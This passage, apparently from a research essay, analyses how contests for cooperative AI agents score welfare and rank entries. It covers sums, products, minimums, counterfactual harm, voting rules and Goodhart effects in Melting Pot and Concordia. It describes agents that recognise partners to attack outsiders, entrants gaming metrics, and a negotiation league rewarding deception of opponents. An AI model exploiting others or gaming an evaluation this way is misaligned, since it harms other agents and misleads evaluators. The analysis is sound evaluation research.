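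A large shift causes a different problem, because it makes the product behave like the sum. If the evaluator adds 100 to every return in the land game, peace scores 130 × 130 × 130 = 2,197,000 and the productive seizure scores 150 × 150 × 100 = 2,250,000, so the killing ranks above peace. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player who is attacked repeatedly could lose hundreds of points over 2,000 steps. A shift large enough to keep that player's return positive would make the product nearly useless for detecting ordinary robbery.

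Counting negative returns as 0 avoids the shift but hides large losses. Mohamed and colleagues do this in Commons Harvest, where an agent loses 50 points each time it is hit. One of their training methods had an average Nash welfare of 15 over eight runs, half that of the selfish agents. In the same runs, the total return averaged −1,604 and the poorest agent's return averaged −522. A run in which the agents lost thousands of points to hits from one another counted no worse towards Nash welfare than one in which they all earned nothing.

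*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) studies how to divide a mixture of desirable and undesirable items fairly, including when everyone must lose. If everyone can gain, fair divisions maximise the product of the gains. If some loss is unavoidable, they are instead related to the product of the losses, and there can be many of them. The product of the losses is useful only for comparing efficient outcomes. It is 16 for returns of (−4, −4) and 12 for (−2, −6), which favours the even split, but it is 100 for (−10, −10), where both agents are worse off.

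In zero-sum games, the players' returns always sum to 0, so the sum can't reveal harm and the equality formula divides by 0. The sign of the product depends on how many players lose, so returns of (10, −5, −5) give 250 and returns of (5, 5, −10) give −250. An evaluator can still calculate the minimum and background return, but a focal player lowers both just by winning. Because of these failures, no single welfare score works for the whole Melting Pot suite.

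### Whether to average first

Evaluators run many episodes. They can calculate a measure in each episode and average the results, or average each player's returns across episodes and then calculate the measure once. The order does not affect the sum, but it can determine whether the other measures reveal a harm.

In Escape Room, three of the five agents have to pay in every successful episode, so the minimum return within an episode can't be above −1. Mohamed and colleagues first average each agent's return over many episodes, which shows whether the agents take turns paying. At first the same three always paid. They then gave agents a running record of past returns that discounted the gains of any agent that had been ahead. The total return fell from 17 to about 13, because the wrong number of agents often pulled the lever, but the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.3.

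Averaging scores across episodes before calculating the measures can also hide harm. Suppose a visitor meets the same three bots in three episodes and leaves a different one with 0 points each time, while the other two earn 30. Each bot averages 20 points, so equality among the bots is 1 and their minimum is 20, even though the minimum within each episode is 0.

The choice between calculating welfare measures within episodes and across them depends on whether the same players meet again. Agents that play together over many episodes can compensate one another later. In Melting Pot, evaluators draw new focal policies for every episode, so a bot that dies in one episode gets no compensation from its killer in the next. Calculating the measures within episodes is therefore safer for Melting Pot.

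### Reading the measures together

Together, the measures distinguish three cases that can look the same on any single measure. The table shows how each measure changes in the land game.

| Case | Focal return | Background return | Sum | Product | Minimum | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, compared with peace | up | down | down, unchanged or up | down | down | down |
| Defence, compared with unchecked aggression | up | down | up | up, unless the aggressor ends near 0 | down | up |
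| Incompetence (equal poverty), compared with peace | down | down | down | down | down | unchanged |

Incompetence is the easiest to recognise, because the focal players lose too. If it affects nobody else, background return doesn't change. Seizure and defence both raise focal return and lower background return, so comparing those two numbers, as the organisers did after the contest, can't distinguish them. Equality distinguishes them in this example, and so does the product if the aggressor keeps enough.

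A failed attack is harder to identify. If A and B invade C's plot and the fight ruins most of the land, all three players may end up with 10 points, and every welfare measure then has the same value as if they had farmed badly.

Interpreting the pattern also requires knowing what to compare an outcome with. Suppose C never attacked anyone and earned its 60 points by working harder on unclaimed land, while A and B were lazy and earned 10 each. If A and B then rob C, the returns become (40, 40, 5). These numbers match the defence case, so every measure calculated from them changes in the same way. To tell robbery from defence, an evaluator has to check who attacked first.

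### Cause and intent

Averages can conceal harm even when the evaluator knows what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. Half of patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but the second kills patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients.

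Richens and colleagues measure harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. Benefit is the reverse. The average effect of an action is then

change in average outcome = expected benefit − expected harm

The first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so survival rates alone can't distinguish them. In the land game, an entry might double C's return to 60 in half of the episodes and reduce it to 0 in the other half. Background return would average 30, the same as in peace.

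An evaluator can measure how an agent affects others by rerunning a simulated game with that agent replaced. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a market with eight companies run by language models, replacing one model at a time with a fixed set of rules. The other seven models stayed in place, and each rerun used the same random seed. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rules did in its position, but its rivals together earned $221,000 less than they did against the rules. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the rules, and its rivals earned $350,000 more.

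Such a test measures what changes when an agent is present, but some of its rivals' losses may come from their own decisions in response. The largest average loss to a single rival in the experiment was about $196,000, for Claude Sonnet 5 when Sol was in the market. Sonnet also spent more on development and innovation whenever it faced Sol. Yan and colleagues offer such responses as a possible explanation and don't treat their results as a full causal analysis. Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were reasonably stable across runs.

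Replacing one agent at a time can also fail to detect harm when two agents would each have caused the same loss. Suppose A and B are both about to kill C. If the evaluator replaces A with a peaceful player, B still kills C, and if the evaluator replaces B instead, A still kills C. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two definitions of harm that lead to different conclusions in this case. On the counterfactual definition, an action harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, so neither A nor B harmed C. On the causal definition, an action harms someone if it is a cause of the harm, so whoever fired the fatal shot harmed C.

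The loss can also be divided between them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares two methods for sharing credit, which work as well for blame. The first measures the change when one agent is removed from the full group, and assigns A and B none of C's 30 lost points. The second averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could join, and assigns them 15 points each. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no method is best for every purpose, because the properties one might want conflict. A contest can avoid this dispute because A and B belong to the same entry, so the organisers can replace both at once.

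Neither definition of harm determines whether an action was justified. In the land game, the aggressor ends up with 55 fewer points when A and B defend themselves than when they don't resist, and A and B cause that loss.

Good outcomes also do not establish good intentions. Of the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Commons Harvest, those with the highest Nash welfare used no information about other players. The researchers had only rescaled each agent's own reward. They therefore do not treat high welfare in that game as evidence of cooperation.

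*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) argues that to judge an agent's intention, an investigator has to ask what it would have decided in other circumstances. Anyone can read the code of the contest's winning program and see that it treats every player that doesn't give the greeting as a target. If the agent is a neural network, evaluators would have to place it beside two peaceful neighbours that differ only in whether they give the greeting, and see whether it attacks only the one that doesn't.

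## How to turn several measures into a ranking

Several measures together can show how an entry affected everyone in a game, but contest organisers also have to choose a winner. They can combine the measures into one number, use some of them as conditions that an entry must meet, or publish them side by side.

Contests between negotiating programs have used more than one measure for years. In the 2022 league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, organisers assessed agents by individual utility and by social welfare, the sum of both negotiators' utilities. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an entrant that came second on individual utility, 0.001 points behind the winner. The 2025 league used individual utility and Nash distance, how far a deal lies from the one that maximises the product of both sides' gains. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating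 Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, rank the top agents by their average score in two negotiating roles, but don't explain how Nash distance affected that score.

### One set of results, several winners

Suppose three entries, A, B and C, finish a contest with the results below. Each column shows a return divided by what the same seats earn when a reference population takes the focal seats. A focal return of 1 means the agents under test earn as much as the reference agents do, and a background return of 1 means the bots earn as much as they do beside the reference agents.

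| Entry | Focal return | Background return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The winner depends on the rule. The last column below gives the focal return A would need to win if its background return stayed at 0.2.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order | Focal return A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal return only | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.90 | A, B, C | already wins |
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.05 | C, B, A | above 1.9 |
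| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.04 | C, B, A | above 5.4 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | B and C tie, then A | cannot win |
| Background at least 0.8, then focal return | out | 1.10 | 0.90 | B, C | cannot win |

Each rule reflects a judgement about how far earnings can make up for harm. With a weighted sum, an entry can make up for any harm by earning enough, and the extra earnings needed to offset each unit of harm are constant. With the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product here, the extra earnings needed rise as the bots earn less. With the minimum or the threshold, A can't make up for the harm by earning more.

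The weights matter as much as the choice of rule. If focal return has weight w and background return has weight 1 − w, C wins when w is below 0.6, B wins between 0.6 and 0.7, and A wins above 0.7. Summing all returns weights each group by its number of players. If a unit of return is worth the same number of points on both scales, eight focal players and one bot give w = 8/9, so A wins, while one focal player and seven bots give w = 1/8, so C wins. The sum therefore gives background return the least weight when a single bot plays with a group of focal players.

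*A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) lets the user set such a weight for a negotiating agent. It handles any weight by maximising individual utility and social welfare separately, then taking the weighted sum of the two. Contest entrants who know the weight could similarly tune their agents to it.

The geometric mean rule in the table does not prevent one bot from ending with nothing, because it averages the bots first and the others can keep that average high. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) notes that maximising the product of payoffs prevents one player from getting nothing, but that product includes every player separately.

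The minimum doesn't depend on the higher of the two numbers, so an entry with (0.9, 3.0) would tie with B and C. Organisers could break the tie by comparing the higher numbers, as Rawls did with the second-worst-off, which would rank C (1.2) above B (1.1).

Using a threshold still requires a judgement about where to set the cut-off. B ranks first at 0.8, only C qualifies at 0.95, and A ranks first again at 0.15. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends using a measure as a standard to meet, because failures often come from maximising a measure. A cap applies the same idea to a weighted sum. If background returns above 1 count as 1, C's equal-weights score falls from 1.05 to 0.95 and B ranks first with 1.00.

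Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, advise against reducing a set of measures to one score. A published profile of the measures would show readers that A's high focal return came with a low background return. Readers could also use it to rule out any entry that another beats on both measures, but none of these three entries beats another on both, so the profile doesn't produce a winner. Organisers could give a prize for each measure, but A would still win the one for focal return.

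### Letting measures or scenarios vote

Voting rules don't need a common scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so only the order of the agents within a task matters. In the Melting Pot Contest, this would have stopped the distance between the baselines from affecting a scenario's weight.

Voting doesn't produce a winner in the three-entry example. Focal return ranks the entries A, B, C and background return ranks them C, B, A, so every pair ties at one vote each. Under the Borda count, an entry gets one point for each entry below it in each ranking, so all three get 2 points.

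Suppose a fourth entry, D, scores (1.0, 0.1). A and B both beat it on both measures. But D has a higher focal return than C, so the Borda scores become 4 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. Adding a weak entry has broken the tie against C. The team that entered A would therefore benefit from persuading someone to enter D.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this kind of instability in real rankings. They took published results for language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and treated each measure, such as accuracy, speed or answer length, as a voter. When they ranked models by average rank, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the subjects.

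Majority voting between pairs had a different problem. On formal logic, the three measures ranked three of the older models as follows:

| Accuracy | Speed | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 on two, so there is no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

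They also identify conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the entries can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one entry highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A, B and C fit this pattern when ordered from most aggressive to most generous. Real contest entries also differ in skill, which could break the pattern. In the MMLU results, the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

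Lanctot and colleagues want a voting rule to meet two conditions. An entry that beats every rival head to head should win overall, and an entry that wins in two separate sets of tasks should still win when the sets are merged. No rule that always names a definite winner guarantees both. The maximal lotteries method does, but it gives each entry a probability, so the organisers might have to draw lots for the prize.

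If scenarios are the voters, each one still needs a rule for ranking the entries. If that rule is focal return, an entry that exploits the bots in every scenario wins every vote.

### Harm compared with what

A low background return is evidence of harm only in comparison with what the bots would otherwise have earned. Idle bots earn nothing beside anyone. An evaluator can estimate the harm by running the same scenario with a reference population in the focal seats:

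H = B_ref − B

Here B is the bots' average return when they play with the entry, and B_ref is their average return when they play with the reference population. When B_ref is zero, the ratios used for A, B and C are undefined, but this difference is still defined.

The choice of reference population can determine whether an entry is scored as harmful or helpful. Suppose the bots earn 30 points each beside agents that do nothing, 24 beside skilled but peaceful agents, and 12 beside raiders. If an entry leaves them with 20 each, its harm is 10, 4 or −8 respectively. Idle agents set too strict a standard, because even a peaceful competitor picks some apples that the bots would have eaten. A reference population of successful contest entries could be too lenient if those entries were exploitative.

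The reference agents should also defend themselves. If they don't, aggressive bots will do very well beside them, and an entry that resists will appear to cause harm.

One check is to repeat the comparison with a second reference. Yan and colleagues did this in a simulated market of eight companies. They replaced each language model first with a fixed set of business rules, and then with a policy that never changed the company's starting settings. For seven of the eight models, both comparisons gave the same result on whether the model raised or lowered the market's total profit.

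The comparison also changed the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gain over the fixed rules in its own company's profit, but it came fifth of eight by the change in the whole market's profit, since its rivals lost more than it gained. The fifth place is uncertain because Sol raised the market's total profit in one of the three random versions of the market and lowered it in the other two.

### The Price of Cooperation

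A similar comparison can be made for a coalition of agents. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. They want to distinguish cooperation that improves the result from collusion that damages it, and define the Price of Cooperation as

PoC = (W_coop − W_base) / |W_base|

W_base is welfare before a group starts to act jointly, and W_coop is welfare afterwards. Kim and colleagues call the cooperation benign if PoC is positive and harmful if it is negative.

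When W is the sum of returns, the sign of PoC can miss a pure transfer from outsiders. In the land game, if two players seize a third player's plot without damaging it, the total return stays at 90 and PoC is 0. If they farm the plot better than its owner did and raise the total to 100, PoC is 10/90, or about 0.11, and the killing counts as benign cooperation.

This matters less in federated learning, where W measures how well the shared model performs and one participant can't simply take another's share of it. A contest could use the product for W, which gives a PoC of −1 for both seizures. It could also report the change for outsiders separately, which is a loss of 30 points for the coalition's victim in both seizures.

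### What each rule would encourage

Entrants would build agents for whichever ranking rule the organisers announced, and a weighted sum can reward agents for letting themselves be exploited. In the contest's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a defecting bot gets 1 point, and so does the bot. If the agent cooperates instead, it gets 0 and the bot gets 5. The average of the two returns rises from 1 to 2.5, so a sum with equal weights rewards the agent for cooperating. The minimum and the product both fall from 1 to 0, so they reward defecting.

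The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism. Its example is an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, which few people would want to deploy. An agent that performs poorly can also look generous. In the simulated market, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned about $53,000 less than the fixed rules did in its place, while its rivals together earned $109,000 more. It ranked fifth by its own gain but third by the change in the whole market's profit.

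Rewarding background return also gives entrants a reason to please the particular bots in the test. Marlshmallows, the winning team in 2023, wrote agents that recognised bots in order to attack them. If the score rewarded background return, agents could use the same recognition method to decide whom to treat well. They might leave apples for anyone who behaves like a bot and take them from every other unfamiliar agent. Testing with bots that entrants haven't seen makes this harder, but less so if those bots behave much like the public ones.

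A threshold encourages entrants to do as much harm as it allows. An entry that leaves the bots with 1.0 times their usual return could take a fifth of that return and still meet a cut-off of 0.8. Thomas and Uminsky describe how people meet targets without serving the targets' purpose. For example, when England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances.

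If equality counts directly towards the score, destroying a player's points can raise the score. Suppose three players could earn 300 points together, and the score is the average of the fraction of those points they earn and their equality. Returns of (60, 10, 10) score (0.27 + 0.58)/2 = 0.43. If somebody destroys 50 of the richest player's points, the returns become (10, 10, 10) and the score rises to (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55, although nobody is better off.

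### Whether several measures are harder to game

The argument for using several measures is that an entrant who manipulates one will usually do badly on another. Thomas and Uminsky cite a management expert who says it is "a lot harder to game several of them at once". For example, one law firm replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a mathematical version of this argument for AI assistants that report whether they have completed a task. If check k catches a false report with probability s_k, and the checks are independent, the share of false reports among claimed successes is at most

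(1 − s_1)(1 − s_2) … (1 − s_K)

Three checks that each catch half of false reports lower this limit to 1/8. But Su assumes that failing one check is enough to make a false report unprofitable. This is true of a set of thresholds but not of a weighted sum, where an entry can make up for a very bad score on one measure with a good score on another.

Welfare measures are not independent, because evaluators calculate them all from the same returns. The sum of all returns follows from focal return, background return and the number of players on each side. Adding it to a score that already includes focal and background return changes their weights but adds nothing new. A measure from another source, such as a record of who attacked first, would add more information.

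Manheim similarly argues that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating if they can cheat in every test the same way. He adds that designers have to work out how people could game each new measure. A combined score can be harder to game, but it can also be harder for designers to see how people might game it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show why picking a winner is especially risky. They model a measure as the true goal plus an error and study the candidates with the highest scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure remains useful even under strong selection. If very large errors are common enough, the top scorers can be worse on the true goal than candidates with slightly lower scores.

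For this second case, they suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%. The contest chose one winner from 23 teams, which is the top 4.3%, and would need a correlation of about 0.999 to stay within this limit.

Averaging several measures with independent errors reduces the typical error. But one very large error can still dominate the average, particularly if scores have no upper limit, as in the contest. This is another reason to cap the scores.

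Organisers could also keep some details secret. Manheim suggests announcing the list of measures in advance and choosing their weights after everyone has acted, though participants may find this unfair. Random weights wouldn't stop exploitation by themselves. If the organisers drew w uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in the three-entry example, A would still win 30% of the time. Manheim also suggests trying to game a measure before adopting it, which seems more useful here. The contest's organisers could have asked a few programmers to write the most profitable agents they could and watched what those agents did.

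### Scoring the use of a skill

Adding a second measure doesn't by itself favour cooperative skills over dual-use ones. Aydoğan and colleagues planned a 2026 negotiation league that would reward agents for the deals they reached and for how well they deceived their opponents. The league might help researchers study deception, but it would reward a skill that is easy to misuse.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* calls for measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, because they could help developers advance the beneficial uses first. Partner recognition is a good test case because an entry can use it to share out cleaning or to choose victims. A ranking that promotes differential progress should reward the first use and penalise the second.

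Penalties should depend on how an entry affects others, not on whether its agents can recognise one another. Suppose that recognition earns an entry 10 points when it attacks outsiders and 2 when it shares out work, and that the organisers deduct a fixed penalty whenever they see agents greeting one another. Any penalty above 2 stops the sharing, but only a penalty above 10 stops the attacks. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty needed to deter harmful behaviour is never higher than the one at which benign cooperation stops, even though the example satisfies their assumptions.

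Giving equal weight to the average focal and background returns takes the effect on background bots into account, but not reliably. If one visitor takes 3 points from one of seven bots, the average focal return rises by 3 and the average background return falls by only 3/7, or about 0.43. The mean of the two rises by about 1.3, so taking the points still improves the visitor's score.

A score could use the combined effect on the bots instead:

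S = ΔF + c · X / m

Here ΔF is the entry's focal return minus that of the reference population, X is the difference in the bots' combined return, and m is the number of focal players. To make harm cost more than generosity earns, the organisers could set c to 2 when X is negative and 0.2 when it is positive. For one visitor, with the reference agents as the starting point, this gives:

| What the visitor does | ΔF | X | S |
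|---|---|---|---|
| recognises a partner and makes a deal that helps both | +3 | +3 | +3.6 |
| recognises an outsider and robs it | +3 | −3 | −3.0 |
| gives its own points away | −3 | +3 | −2.4 |
| lets a defecting bot exploit it | −1 | +4 | −0.2 |

The first two rows have the same skill and the same private gain, but the score rises in one and falls in the other. A pure transfer lowers the score whenever c for losses is above 1, however many players gain or lose. In the last row, c for gains has to be below 1/4, or being exploited would raise the visitor's score.

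The rule has some of the same problems as its parts. It would penalise an entry that defends itself better than the reference agents, so organisers might leave scenarios with aggressive bots out of the harm term. Chance differences in the bots' returns would also lower the score on average, because losses count ten times as much as gains, so the organisers would need to average X over many episodes before applying c. But averaging could hide an entry that greatly lowers the bots' returns in some episodes and greatly raises them in others.

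Scoring outcomes also doesn't show how easily a method could be misused. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and a score like S rewards agents for tending to use a skill well during the test. A team could win with an excellent method for recognising partners and publish the code, which others could then use for attacks. To favour skills that are hard to misuse, organisers would have to examine what others could do with the winning methods.

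### Ranking within each game

The contest's organisers also wished they had ranked teams within each game. Suppose a specialist comes first of 23 teams in two games and last in the other two, while a steadier team comes fifth in all four. Their average ranks are 12 and 5, so the steadier team finishes ahead, however large the specialist's two winning scores were.

Ranks limit the effect of extreme scores, but they also hide how serious a harm is. If teams are ranked by background return, a team that leaves the bots with 0.79 could place just above one that leaves them with 0.1. A separate threshold on harm in each game would catch serious harm even if it occurs in only one game. For example, an entry with background returns of 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 passes a cut-off of 0.8 on the average, which is 0.9, but fails in the fourth game if the same cut-off applies to each game.

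## Other remedies: better scenarios and ability profiles

The ranking rules above are all meant to fix the score, but the problem may instead lie in the scenarios. If an entry could win a scenario only by cooperating, its focal return would already be good evidence of cooperation, and organisers would have little need for other welfare measures. On this view, the 2023 contest went wrong because agents could win too many of its scenarios without cooperating.

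### The case for fixing the scenarios

In the prisoner's dilemma arena, a change of scenario can make an extra measure unnecessary. A visitor placed with bots that always cooperate earns most by defecting. If the organisers replace those bots with seven that each start defecting once the visitor has defected on them, constant cooperation earns a higher focal return than constant defection under the same scoring formula. Over 25 encounters spread across the seven bots, constant defection earns 5 points from each bot once and 1 point in each of the other 18 encounters, a total of 53, while constant cooperation earns 75.

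Unlike a combined score, this approach doesn't require organisers to choose weights or decide how large a gain makes up for someone else's loss. It also doesn't penalise an entry for defending itself, and entrants have no reason to raise the bots' returns, because those returns don't count.

A scenario qualifies only if no harmful strategy earns more than the best cooperative one. This is hard to check because designers can only rule out strategies they think of. In 2023, for example, they did not anticipate agents that greet one another and attack everyone else.

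An automated search would help. Trivedi and colleagues had results from suitable agents, called exploiters, which had trained directly on test scenarios. The organisers used them to help set the scale for the contest's scores. They could also have compared the bots' returns beside an exploiter and beside a peaceful agent. A scenario fails this test if the exploiter earns more than the peaceful agent and the bots earn much less beside the exploiter. But the test relies on background return, which is a welfare measure, so designers who want to leave such measures out of the ranking still need one to build the scenarios.

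A more basic objection is that where harming others never benefits the agent, a selfish agent that expects retaliation behaves just like an agent that wouldn't exploit anyone. Both cooperate with the retaliating bots and earn 75 points. They behave differently only beside bots that can't or won't retaliate, and this remedy would remove those scenarios. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent treats the defenceless has to keep some scenarios where exploitation benefits the agent, and measure what happens to the victims.

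### Inferring abilities from scores

Researchers can also keep the same scenarios and analyse the results in more detail. Tešić and colleagues did this in September 2025 with the focal scores from the contest's 51 final scenarios. The organisers had tagged each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 cooperative demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness.

Partner choice, ostracism and time pressure always occurred in the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning. Dropping these duplicates left 13 tags. Tešić and colleagues reasoned that a demand should make a scenario harder, so they kept only the seven tags that were associated with lower scores: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, playing as a visitor, and a tag called "prosocial newcomers".

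They then rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and modelled each entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one per demand:

expected score = λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_7

If the scenario includes demand j, λ_j is θ_j, the entry's ability to meet that demand. Otherwise it is ρ, the entry's "base chance". All these numbers lie between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one.

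Nobody observes θ_j or ρ directly. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possible values for each and gives more weight to those that fit the entry's scores. It initially puts equal weight on every value of an ability and more weight on high values of the base chance.

The average estimates for the winning team's best entry and an entry from a different team show how this works.

| | Base chance | Reciprocity ability | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity only |
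|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team's entry | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 |
| Other team's entry | 0.803 | 0.705 | 0.803⁷ = 0.22 | 0.803⁶ × 0.705 = 0.19 |

The winning team's entry is expected to score about a third more than its rival in scenarios that make none of the seven demands, and about a quarter less in scenarios that demand reciprocity. The mix of scenarios can therefore determine which entry wins. Small differences in base chance also matter more than they appear to, because the formula raises the base chance to the sixth or seventh power.

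### What the profiles suggest about the contest

Tešić and colleagues interpreted an entry's profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in that entry's held-out scores. Among these entries, the higher-scoring ones had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did better where no cooperative demand was present. Some lower-scoring entries were stronger in reciprocity and convention following. Teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly distinguished the entries.

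Several entries that had learned by trial and error also had high base chances, so the pattern isn't limited to hand-written programs. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their edge in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. A contest that demanded more cooperation might have ranked the same entries differently, which supports the case for better scenarios.

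Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that general competence could produce the same pattern. An agent that navigates quickly and rarely gets stuck will do well in a scenario that requires nothing else, whether or not it can cooperate.

The choice of tags also affects the result, because keeping only demands associated with low scores makes entries likely to look better where those demands are absent. The six discarded tags may also be informative. If entries scored higher in scenarios meant to test some cooperative ability, those scenarios may have been easy to exploit. Tešić and colleagues suggest that such tags might represent useful abilities if inverted, but they had too little data to try this.

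### Why an ability profile can still miss harm

The model's only measure of success is focal return, so an "ability" is a tendency to earn points in scenarios with a certain tag. The winning team's entry has an estimated visitor ability of 0.97, and no other team has an entry above 0.76. A visitor can earn a high return by fitting in with local habits, by defecting on bots that always cooperate, or by eating apples while the bots clean the river, and the model counts all three as visitor ability.

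Trivedi and colleagues had encountered the same ambiguity with an earlier set of profiles for eight entries. They rated the winner as very good at defence, yet its program for Territory: Rooms hunts down any bot it can reach. The tag describes what the scenario was meant to require, but an agent may have scored well by other means.

However, the formula does not require focal return. Researchers could fit a similar model to the difference between the bots' returns when they play with an entry and when they play with a reference population. The resulting profile would show the kinds of scenario in which the entry reduces the bots' returns most. This would add the welfare measure that the finer analysis currently lacks.

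The method has weaknesses even as a profile of focal success. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for these are imprecise. For the winning team's entry, the 94% probability range for reciprocity is 0.38 to 0.45, but for teaching it is 0.61 to 0.93. For several entries, neither this model nor three standard prediction methods predicted scores well.

The model also leaves out which of the four games a scenario belongs to. If most scenarios that demand reciprocity came from the prisoner's dilemma arena, an entry that was merely bad at that game would appear to lack reciprocity. The winner did badly in that arena, which could explain part of its low reciprocity estimate.

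Finally, the model's predictive accuracy may not carry over to new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues averaged scores over blocks of five episodes and held back a fifth of these blocks for testing. If they chose the test blocks at random, nearly all of them came from scenarios that also appeared in the training data. Predicting scores in those scenarios is easier than predicting how an agent would do in a new one.

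### The Concordia Contest

Many of the organisers of the 2023 contest ran a successor in 2024 for agents based on language models. It used Concordia, a software library in which agents describe in ordinary text what they say and try to do. A "Game Master", as in a tabletop role-playing game, then decides what happens. Smith and colleagues published their report on the 2024 contest in December 2025.

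The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. All agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions it considers before acting. The organisers made every team use the same model so that none could win by paying for a better one.

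There were five text-based substrates:

| Substrate | Situation | What agents have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | promises that others believe and keep |
| Pub Coordination | friends with different tastes choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | meeting in the same place |
| Haggling | two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit | a deal that profits both sides |
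| Labor Collective Action | workers choose each day between striking and earning a wage | enough strikers to win higher pay |
| State Formation | the elders of two villages face raiders | an alliance that their villagers will support |

The organisers varied the time, place and number of players, and kept 14 scenarios hidden for the final evaluation. As in Melting Pot, an agent could be in the majority or the minority.

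The main intended change was that an agent could do well only through mutual gain. In the protocol Smith and colleagues propose, designers first divide the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and uncooperative ones. The score is the share of all players, focal and background, who act cooperatively.

Counting cooperators avoids having to compare one player's welfare with another's. Suppose a visitor joins seven bots that always cooperate. The share of cooperators is 8/8 if the visitor also cooperates and 7/8 if it defects, even though defecting raises its own return.

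The share of agents that cooperate doesn't reflect how much a defector takes. In a group of eight, one defector lowers the share by 1/8 whether it takes one point or everything. The share also depends heavily on an agent's partners. A cooperator among seven agents that always defect gets 1/8, while an exploiter among seven cooperators gets 7/8, so evaluators can only compare entries that faced the same partners.

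### How the organisers actually scored the agents

The 2024 ranking used agents' own returns rather than the share of cooperators. Smith and colleagues present their protocol as an ideal that budget and time made hard to carry out in full. According to their appendix, a language model served as the reward model in each environment and gave agents a number based on how events turned out, and the organisers treated an agent's own returns as its cooperation score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) had announced to entrants that the ranking would use average returns.

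The contest therefore relied on focal return again, and assumed that only cooperators could achieve a high one. The same kind of assumption had failed in 2023. Smith and colleagues say that defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own performance, which allows for exceptions. They included some uncooperative partners in the final scenarios to see whether agents could cope without being exploited. They also acknowledge that the test scenarios offered chances to exploit others' irrational behaviour.

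Even a scenario that requires mutual gain can reward an agent for taking almost all of the gain for itself. Suppose a seller in a haggling game has paid 2 coins for some apples, and a focal buyer can resell them for 5. Any price in between leaves both with a profit, and the profits add up to 3 coins. At a price of 3.50, each makes 1.50. At 2.10, the buyer makes 2.90 and the seller 0.10.

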